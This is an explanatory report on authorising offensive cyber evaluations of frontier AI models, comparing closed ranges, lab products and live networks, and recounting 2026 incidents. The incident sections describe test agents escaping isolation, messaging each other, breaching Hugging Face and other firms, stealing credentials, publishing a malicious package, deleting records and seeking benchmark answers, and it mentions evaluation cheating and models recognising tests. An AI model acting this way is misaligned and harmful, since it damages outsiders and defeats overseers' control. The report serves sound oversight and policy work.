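# Who should authorise offensive cyber evaluations of frontier AI models

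## What is an offensive cyber evaluation, and what does it mean to authorise one?

An offensive cyber evaluation is a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers run such tests on their own models before release, and they also give specialist firms and government institutes access to run them. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and they work as agents. A person sets a goal and supplies tools, and the model then acts over many steps without further direction. The tests borrow much from penetration testing, in which an organisation pays professionals to break into its own network and report how they did it. A penetration tester usually needs to settle terms with one client, whereas an AI evaluation can involve a company that built the model, a second that runs the test and a third whose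 computers the model attacks, with a government in any of these roles.

### What evaluators ask of a model

The simplest tests are sets of security questions, which measure knowledge, but most of the interest is now in tests where the model has to act. The Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry association, describes the usual methods in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In a capture-the-flag exercise, evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, behind a security weakness on an isolated machine. They give the model a command line, standard hacking tools and a scaffold, which is software that passes the result of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next. The model succeeds if it returns the flag.

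The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a suite of small tasks of this kind. They cover skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the finished product), according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI rates each task by the time a human expert would need, up to 12 hours. Private evaluators do similar work for developers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on an OpenAI model by one such firm, Irregular, gives separate scores for attacking networks, for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and for evading detection.

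A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model attacks a simulated computer network. It has to survey the network, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and reach a final objective, so a failure halfway can end the whole attempt. One AISI range, a corporate network called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained a foothold, and AISI acknowledges that the ranges have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Some evaluators look for more realistic targets because of gaps like these.

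### Why they reduce the safeguards

Developers train their public models to refuse requests for help with an attack, and many add classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Both make it harder to measure what a model can do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the agent systems it tested, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, used the same underlying models and met no refusals, and one version of it outscored nine of the ten human professionals in the study. A tester who stopped at the refusals would have missed the ability that an attacker could find by getting past them.

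Evaluators often weaken or remove a model's refusals and filters to see its full ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers commonly test before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again close to release. The first round measures what the model can do, and the second measures how much of that the safeguards prevent. Outside testers need the developer's help for the first kind of test because the developer controls the filters. AISI has that help as a trusted testing partner.

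Giving a model internet access is a separate decision from removing its filters, though evaluators have often made the two together. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that staff deliberately gave agents internet access in some cyber tests so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI now requires an active justification for giving agents this access. The caution makes sense, because a model with internet access and no filters has lost two barriers at once. Three US agencies issued guidance on AI testing in October 2026, aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

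Scores from such tests do not measure what an ordinary customer could get from the public version of a model. They are also not an upper limit, since the same model may score higher with a better scaffold or a larger computing budget.

### What the results are for

These evaluations matter most in decisions about release. Large developers publish frameworks that set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad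 goal.

Such findings can change how a company handles a model well before release. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment.

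Deciding whether a score crosses a threshold takes a lot of judgement. Most company frameworks cover two risks: that a model might let people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and that it might run whole attacks unaided. But they use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which each developer interprets for itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise many thresholds for being based only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real harm. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider several evaluations together when making decisions, because one result is unlikely to be conclusive. Anyone asked to approve a hazardous test can fairly ask what it would add to the safer ones.

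Results also help developers choose safeguards. If a model is strong at one stage of an attack, the developer can train it to refuse requests for help with that stage or monitor for them more closely.

Defenders use the findings too. The British government uses AISI's measurements in its preparations, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. After an OpenAI model completed AISI's hardest range in late 2026, the NCSC told organisations to take legacy systems offline and treat cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

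### Five settings for a test

Much of the argument over authorisation depends on what the model is attacking and who relies on it. It helps to distinguish five settings.

Setting A is a closed cyber range, a simulated network with no route to real systems. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency, describes ranges as a "safe, legal environment" and notes that they can include an imitation internet with its own web pages and email. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the real internet switched off. A range with an open internet connection does not belong in setting A, even if its targets are simulated.

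Setting B is real software or equipment on the tester's own machines. One example is Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a set of challenges in which models attack physical phones, routers, databases and other current products. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. In one challenge, the model can at first only send a phone a text message, and must gain control that survives a restart. The firm can reset the phone afterwards, and no customer loses anything if the model breaks it. Knowledge of a flaw is harder to contain, because every other phone of that type may have the same flaw. Irregular therefore reports new flaws to the manufacturers.

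AISI carried out a related exercise on itself. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of their research platform, which was separate from the working platform and held no real data. The weaknesses they found also existed in the working platform, but the exercise falls under B because nobody's work depended on the copy. If the engineers had tested the working platform, AISI would have been both the tester and the consenting owner, and the test would have belonged in the next setting.

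Setting C is the working network of an organisation that has consented. In the study by Lin and colleagues, for example, agents attacked a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in use. Even routine steps carry risk there. A large scan can slow a service until it fails, and some attacks on a database can delete its contents. The university's disclosure policy banned destructive actions and protected testers who followed its rules. One researcher watched the agents throughout and could end a session, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The institution gave consent, but the researchers recognised that their tests could still affect users who had no part in the study.

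Setting D is the working network of an organisation that has not consented to being tested. A test can end up in this setting without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, Metz reported for Bloomberg in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

In Setting E, a government body attacks a foreign criminal's or state's system under its own legal authority. For example, an agency might direct a model against a ransomware gang's server without asking the gang's permission, and treat the operation partly as a test of the model.

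Only settings C, D and E are live tests, meaning that the model acts on systems that real people or organisations use. A live test can be done with consent, and using real equipment is not enough to make a test live. The phones in setting B, for example, are real, but nobody is carrying them.

### Three permissions

Authorising an evaluation involves three separate permissions, and different bodies may hold them.

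Test approval is the responsible organisation's decision that an evaluation may start. In their voluntary October 2026 guidance, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advise organisations to do a structured risk assessment first and to begin only when their leadership is satisfied with the result, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

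When an outside firm runs the test, approval may have two stages, because the developer must also decide about supplying the model. After two outside testers had incidents with its models, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. In its account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI also promised to give testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. All of this concerns whether the risk is acceptable and does not give anyone a right to enter another organisation's computers.

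That right normally comes from the owner's consent, which is permission from whoever controls a system to test it. Security professionals write the terms down as rules of engagement. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the parties settle these before the test, and the team may then carry out the defined activities without further permission. The consent covers only some machines, and it may allow a tester to prove that a flaw exists while forbidding any damage.

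Keeping an AI agent within those limits is a further difficulty. OpenAI describes the "authorization boundary" of a July 2026 AISI test as the simulated network only. However, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had not explicitly told them how they could use it. A human tester can be expected to remember the terms of a signed agreement, but a limit in the evaluator's paperwork does not restrain a model unless someone also puts it into the model's instructions or, more reliably, into the network controls.

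State authority is a government body's legal power to act on a computer system without the owner's consent. Being part of the government does not give a body this power over every target. AISI is part of the British state, but it classed its agents' actions against outsiders as unsanctioned.

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model on a bank's working network, and the bank, as the owner, consents in writing. If the developer's leadership has not accepted the risk, perhaps because nobody has built a way to stop the model partway through, test approval is missing and the test should wait. Now suppose the leadership approves, and during the test the model follows a connection from the bank to a separate payments company. The approval and the bank's consent remain in place, but the payments company has not consented and the bank does not control that company's machines, so the test is now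 in setting D. The finance ministry's support would not change this unless a law gave the ministry power over the payments company's systems.

| Setting | Live? | Test approval | Owner's consent | State authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Closed cyber range | No | Needed | Tester controls the range | Not needed |
| B. Real software on the tester's machines | No | Needed | Tester controls the machines | Not needed |
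| C. Consenting organisation's network | Yes | Needed | Needed from the organisation | Not needed |
| D. Non-consenting organisation's network | Yes | Cannot replace consent | Missing | Missing |
| E. Foreign target under government authority | Yes | Needed | Missing | Needed |

### The candidates

Several kinds of body could give one or more of these permissions:

- The developer built the model, controls its safeguards and decides whether to release it.
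- A private evaluator, such as Irregular, designs the test and runs it on the developer's behalf.
- The system owner controls the computers that the model would attack, and bears the first losses if something breaks.
- A civilian agency tests models or defends networks outside the military chain of command. Britain has AISI. The United States has CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), which chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the NSA and the defence department, according to NIST (2026).
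- An intelligence agency, such as the NSA, brings classified knowledge of how real attackers work.
- A military command, such as US Cyber Command, conducts operations in foreign networks.
- A minister or president could approve individual operations and answer for them politically.
- A court could examine a request from outside the body that wants to run the test.

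## Do evaluators need live targets, or are simulated networks enough?

Evaluators who keep a model on a closed range, or on equipment they own, need no outside owner's consent and no state authority. Those permissions matter only if there is a good reason to let a model act on somebody's working network. The usual reason is that a simulation may leave out things that decide whether an attack would succeed. But live targets are poorly suited to measurement in several ways, and in 2026 evaluators learned a lot from simulated networks and from real products in a laboratory.

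### Why evaluators want more realistic targets

The older tests have become too easy for the best models. AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so well that AISI could barely measure them with its suite of small tasks. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped it at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time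 horizon.

Many benchmarks also rely on flaws whose causes, patches or methods of attack are already public, as Irregular points out. The model may still have to build the system, reach the right part of the code and adapt the attack. But it can succeed partly from memory, and its success does not show that it could find an unreported flaw. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold refers to zero-day exploits, so tests on published flaws alone cannot establish whether a model has reached it.

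Many ranges also lack active defenders. In a well-run company, a noisy attack might lead a security team to cut the attacker off, so tests on a range without defenders may overstate what a model could do to a careful organisation. Simulations can also understate what a model could do, because working networks often contain forgotten servers, old software and accounts that nobody closed, and a tidy simulation has fewer of these.

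A model in a simulated network may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's first attempts to prevent this, the agent worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the operators was, and it pieced together when AISI had done some of its research. A model that recognises its evaluator might behave better, or try less hard, than it would in a real attack. A live network would probably contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, although evaluators can also get better at removing such clues from simulations.

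### The drawbacks of live targets

A live test can harm people who never agreed to it. The network owner's consent reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because customers and suppliers also depend on the network. Closed ranges avoid the problem only while they remain isolated from real systems. AISI's August 2026 incident report describes agents acting against real people and organisations during tests that compared two simulated networks.

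Live results are also hard to reproduce. Irregular says the outcome of a search for new flaws in real systems depends on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. Once the tester discloses a flaw, finding it again is not a fair test of the next model. A flaw may also be useless against a given organisation, for example if the organisation never runs the faulty part of the program.

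Test results from live networks can be hard to interpret. Suppose a bank lets evaluators test one model in March and another in June, and the second model gets less far. The second model may be less capable, or the bank may have fixed the flaws that the first one found. Repeated attempts would help, but few banks would accept a dozen attacks from scratch, and their security staff would learn from each one. A single success proves that the model can succeed, but a single failure is much weaker evidence, because the evaluators cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the attempt failed by chance.

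### What closed ranges have already shown

AISI can run the same attack on a cyber range many times under the same conditions and count the successes. Its 2026 results cover three simulated networks.

| Range | Simulated target | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
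| The Last Ones | As above | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| Cooling Tower | As above | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

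The Last Ones is a network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets, with weaknesses that AISI's experts arranged into a chain for the attacker to follow. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in spring 2026. AISI then received a later version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones twice as often and was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. This improvement came without a new model release, so an approval that gives only a model's name may cover a more capable system than the approver had in mind.

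Zero Energy addresses several complaints about older tests. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which watches individual machines for signs of attack.

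The most important difference is that AISI planted no route through the network (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Its designers had no intended solution, so a model could not succeed by remembering one. Each model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login details. AISI told it to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of a password, for the main administrator account in the research zone, and gave it no other guidance.

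The two Astra models worked somewhat like security researchers. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve this one.

These perfect scores bring back the problem of tests that are too easy. If a later model also solves every run, the success rate will not show how much better it is. Time and cost can still separate models for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI can also make the range harder, which is much easier than finding a company willing to be the next target.

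### How far the Zero Energy results reach

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists many limits to its findings. It notes at the outset that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. The range had automatic endpoint protection, but no human or AI security team responded to what it found. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the imaginary company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

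A mistake in the setup makes the results harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the externally facing machines. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but because of this error, the test measured what a model can do inside a network better than whether it can get in. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

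The models might also be capable of more than they achieved in these tests. AISI describes its results as a minimum and notes that a human guiding the agent could improve them.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned in the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. He said they also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, partly because the NCSC commonly encounters weak security. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

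Haigh's estimate shows how a range can inform a decision. The NCSC combined AISI's result with what it already knew about how companies protect themselves, and on that basis told them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Tests on many real networks might have produced a more exact estimate but would have taken time, and Haigh expects open models, which anyone can download, to reach similar cyber ability during 2027.

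### Real products in a laboratory

Irregular built FrontierCyber to make realistic searches repeatable without relying on tests with known answers. The firm resets the target products before each run and gives every model the same objective, tools and starting position. In one challenge, the model must build a website that takes control of the browser that opens it. In another, it must write a data file that makes a program read memory it should not access.

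Irregular confirms success with a hidden flag, but it also looks for partial success that a pass-or-fail test would miss. For example, a phone's web browser shouldn't be able to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

Using real products makes it harder to compare models, because a task that needed original research in June may need only a web search by September. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same set of challenges and at the same time.

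In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reported success rates of 63% on challenges rated Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top band, Elite, so the benchmark still has room to measure stronger models. The difficulty ratings look rough, though, because Sol did about equally well in all three lower bands and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular has to predict difficulty before anyone knows a solution, and it advises readers to judge a model across the whole suite rather than by any single challenge.

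FrontierCyber considerably weakens the case for live targets. Its early runs uncovered new flaws in several real products, and one model combined multiple flaws to reach private information on a phone. Evaluators can test for such abilities without targeting someone else's phone. But the benchmark leaves out the organisation around a product, including the staff who might notice an attack. Irregular says that future challenges could require a model to reach its goal without setting off alerts, which would fill part of this gap.

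### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

For *The Offensive Frontier*, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells cyber services, instead set up 18 American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers against a test network that it calls "production-grade". The firm ranked the models on its Cyber Weapon Index by how well they carried out the full "kill chain", the stages of an attack from first survey to final goal. It concluded that a leading frontier model can complete the whole chain without human help.

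Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs and ignored the models' claims about what they had done. This method is useful because it guards against false reports of success and uses the same evidence a defender would have to work from. Scores need this kind of checking. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The conclusions call for more caution, because Booz Allen presents its findings as grounds for immediate action and sells cyber services, so it benefits when clients agree. One of its guiding questions was how the United States could use AI agents to gain an advantage in both attack and defence. A government contractor can reasonably study that, but it is a different question from whether a model is safe to release. The Index does show that a tester can build a network to working standards and collect detailed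 evidence from it without using anyone's live network.

### Is the score about the model or its tools?

A score on any of these tests depends on both the model's ability and the tools around it. A weaker model can score higher with a scaffold that keeps good notes or recovers well from errors, and a clumsy scaffold can lower a stronger model's score. In the university network study described earlier, agent systems built on the same models performed very differently.

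The computing budget has a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two AISI ranges. Each doubling of the computing used during the attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks recent models would benefit from more.

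When a model does badly on a range, the cause may be a poor scaffold or too small a budget, even if the evaluators suspect the simulation and ask for something more realistic. Improving the scaffold or raising the budget first is cheaper and safer. A live target would fix neither problem, and it would add another unknown, the state of the target's defences, to a score that already combines the model with its tools. An approver could reasonably ask for results from a second scaffold and a larger budget before considering a live target.

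### Which questions need a live network?

Settings A and B can provide most of what a developer needs to know before release. On a closed range, evaluators can find out whether a model completes a long attack without help, how much its safeguards reduce that ability, and whether it outperforms the previous model under the same conditions. By running real products on their own machines, they can test whether it finds and exploits unknown flaws.

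Defenders are harder to reproduce. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes novel attacks on well-defended targets, and an unguarded network is a weak substitute for one. But AISI is developing ranges with active defences, and an evaluator could also hire an experienced security team to protect a closed network while the model attacks it. The team could repeat the exercise with other models, and no outsider would be at risk. The exercise would still be somewhat artificial, because the team would expect an attack, while a company's security staff have to notice one among the ordinary activity of thousands of users.

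Evaluators can measure that in Setting C. The owner can consent and tell only a few senior people, so that the security team reacts as it normally would.

Setting C also suits questions about a particular organisation. A test on an imaginary company will not show whether a frontier model could reach a particular bank's payment systems. Financial regulators already supervise tests of real banks with human attackers. The bank would probably learn more about its defences than the developer would about its model, which is a reason for the bank, rather than the developer, to propose the test. Government departments are in a similar position. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department that is exploring how to use frontier models safely in the government's own cyber defence.

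It is hard to think of a measurement that requires setting D. A test can be more informative when the security team does not know about it, but evaluators gain nothing by also testing without the owner's consent.

Setting E is different because the network's owner would never agree to the test. If a military or intelligence agency wants to know whether a model works against a particular foreign adversary's network, a copy may not be good enough, especially if the agency knows little about the original. That information could matter a great deal to someone planning an operation, but a developer doesn't need it to decide whether to release a model to the public.

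## What happened when AI tests reached real companies in 2026?

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into the working systems of outside organisations during cyber tests that came to light between July and September 2026. Nothing in the public record suggests that a developer planned a test against a company that had not agreed to take part. The companies say they thought the models were in closed environments (setting A), but the models ended up in setting D. Five questions help to compare the cases: who approved the test, what they believed its limits were, who could stop it, who first found out about the break-in, and who told the victim. The published accounts answer some of these questions well but barely address others.

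### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It wanted to measure the full cyber ability of a research model that only a few of its staff used, and it also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that both models had reduced refusals and ran without classifiers. They had no direct internet access but could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own network so that agents would not need to connect to the internet.

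The agents got out through Artifactory. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from the first notice by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet against the rules, in earlier work |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of Artifactory |
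| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover the takeover and take Artifactory offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
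| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and staff start to shut ExploitGym down |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The alert on 27 June matters most for the question of approval. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network. They could have stopped the run then, two weeks before the break-in. After the discovery on 5 July, staff revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported the new one to JFrog. The tests then restarted, and agents were on the internet within about a day.

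OpenAI describes the testing as routine and does not say who approved it or the restart. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that agents were messaging one another, or why this mattered. Whoever approved the restart may not have known about the messages, which responders had noted on 27 June. OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides to pause an activity and who approves restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear before.

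Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they count from different events. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers 17,613 actions, starting on 9 July with the first the company could recover, and includes the agents' preparations on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of them.

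The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym, so they went there to get them. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and internal messaging. According to a Hugging Face statement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark called CyberGym. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services and used one of them to relay their traffic.

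Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted monitoring spotted the activity. Its staff removed the attacker, replaced the credentials and went to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's tools flagged odd activity on its own network, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after that. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own store. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face thus learned from OpenAI who the attacker was a week after removing it.

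METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risks, sent three unpaid reviewers to OpenAI for a total of six days to examine how the agents had behaved. Redwood Research says the review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. The review is therefore little help in understanding the decision of 27 June.

### Anthropic's review of its own records

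OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review found that models had entered the working systems of three organisations without permission. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular.

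Each time, Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online, and the instructions did not limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection.

In the incident with the most serious direct impact, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company behind that website, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of working data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

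Claude Mythos 5 instead published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

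These runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave a person plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching closely enough to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over, and the biggest gap was in outside firms' tests.

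Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It halted all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents by the next, and contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published, but has since notified everyone affected. Hugging Face had caught a much noisier attack within days, but an evaluator cannot count on the victim to raise the alarm.

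The first review was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Members of Congress had already complained, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and the January incident took more than twice as long to find.

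### Meta and Google

Much less is public about Meta. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. In early August, Meta confirmed an incident and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed the same fault and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. These accounts leave out the victim's name, the date of the attack, who first noticed it and whether anyone told the victim.

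Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes another fictional company that shared a real company's name. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time once it identified the company as real. Irregular says it notified the affected developers in late July, which is probably how Google found out, though Google may have known earlier. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said her team had contacted the three companies and "ensured the three entities were made aware" (Republic World, *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*), but she gave no date.

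Google did not tell the public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion by itself. This is a poor rule for deciding what to disclose, because guessing one's way into a protected system is an intrusion even if nothing breaks, and publicity helps other evaluators. For example, Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published.

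### One evaluator, several developers

Irregular was involved in incidents at all four developers. The Hugging Face attack happened inside OpenAI's own test environment, but Willison quotes an OpenAI statement about a separate test at Irregular. In that test, a fictional target's name matched a real domain, the environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model exploited the real website. One faulty set-up could therefore expose outsiders to several companies' models.

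It is still unclear what the companies had agreed. Irregular told the *Wall Street Journal* that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and said the evaluations were typically connected to the internet. If that is right, Irregular may have considered internet access normal while a developer was telling its model it had none. Each side could then have approved its own part of the test in good faith without anyone checking that the two parts were consistent.

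| Case | Who approved it? | What limits did they believe in? | Who could stop it? | Who found out first? | Who told the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not disclosed | No internet, packages through Artifactory only | OpenAI's staff; Hugging Face could cut off access | Hugging Face | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI identified the attacker |
| Anthropic | Not disclosed | No internet | Anthropic or Irregular, but neither noticed in time | Anthropic | Anthropic |
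| Meta | Not disclosed | No internet | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google | Not disclosed | No internet | Not disclosed; the model stopped by itself | Unclear | Google |

The companies have published a good deal about what their models did, almost minute by minute in OpenAI's case, but very little about who accepted the risk. It is hard to tell whether an approver considered an escape and thought it unlikely, or whether the tests ran under a standing permission that nobody revisited. The remedy depends on which happened, because better information might help an approver who misjudged the risk but would not help if no approver reviewed the test.

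### What better approval could have caught

Most of the failures in the Irregular cases were ordinary. Before the model started, somebody could have checked whether its machine could reach the internet. A quick search would have shown that the name chosen for a fictional company belonged to a real one. An approver could also have asked who would watch the run and whether that person could end it. When outside testers use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, the company now asks them to verify each time that the test environment is isolated and to run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its scope. Federal agencies issued their voluntary guidance only in October, too late for any of these tests.

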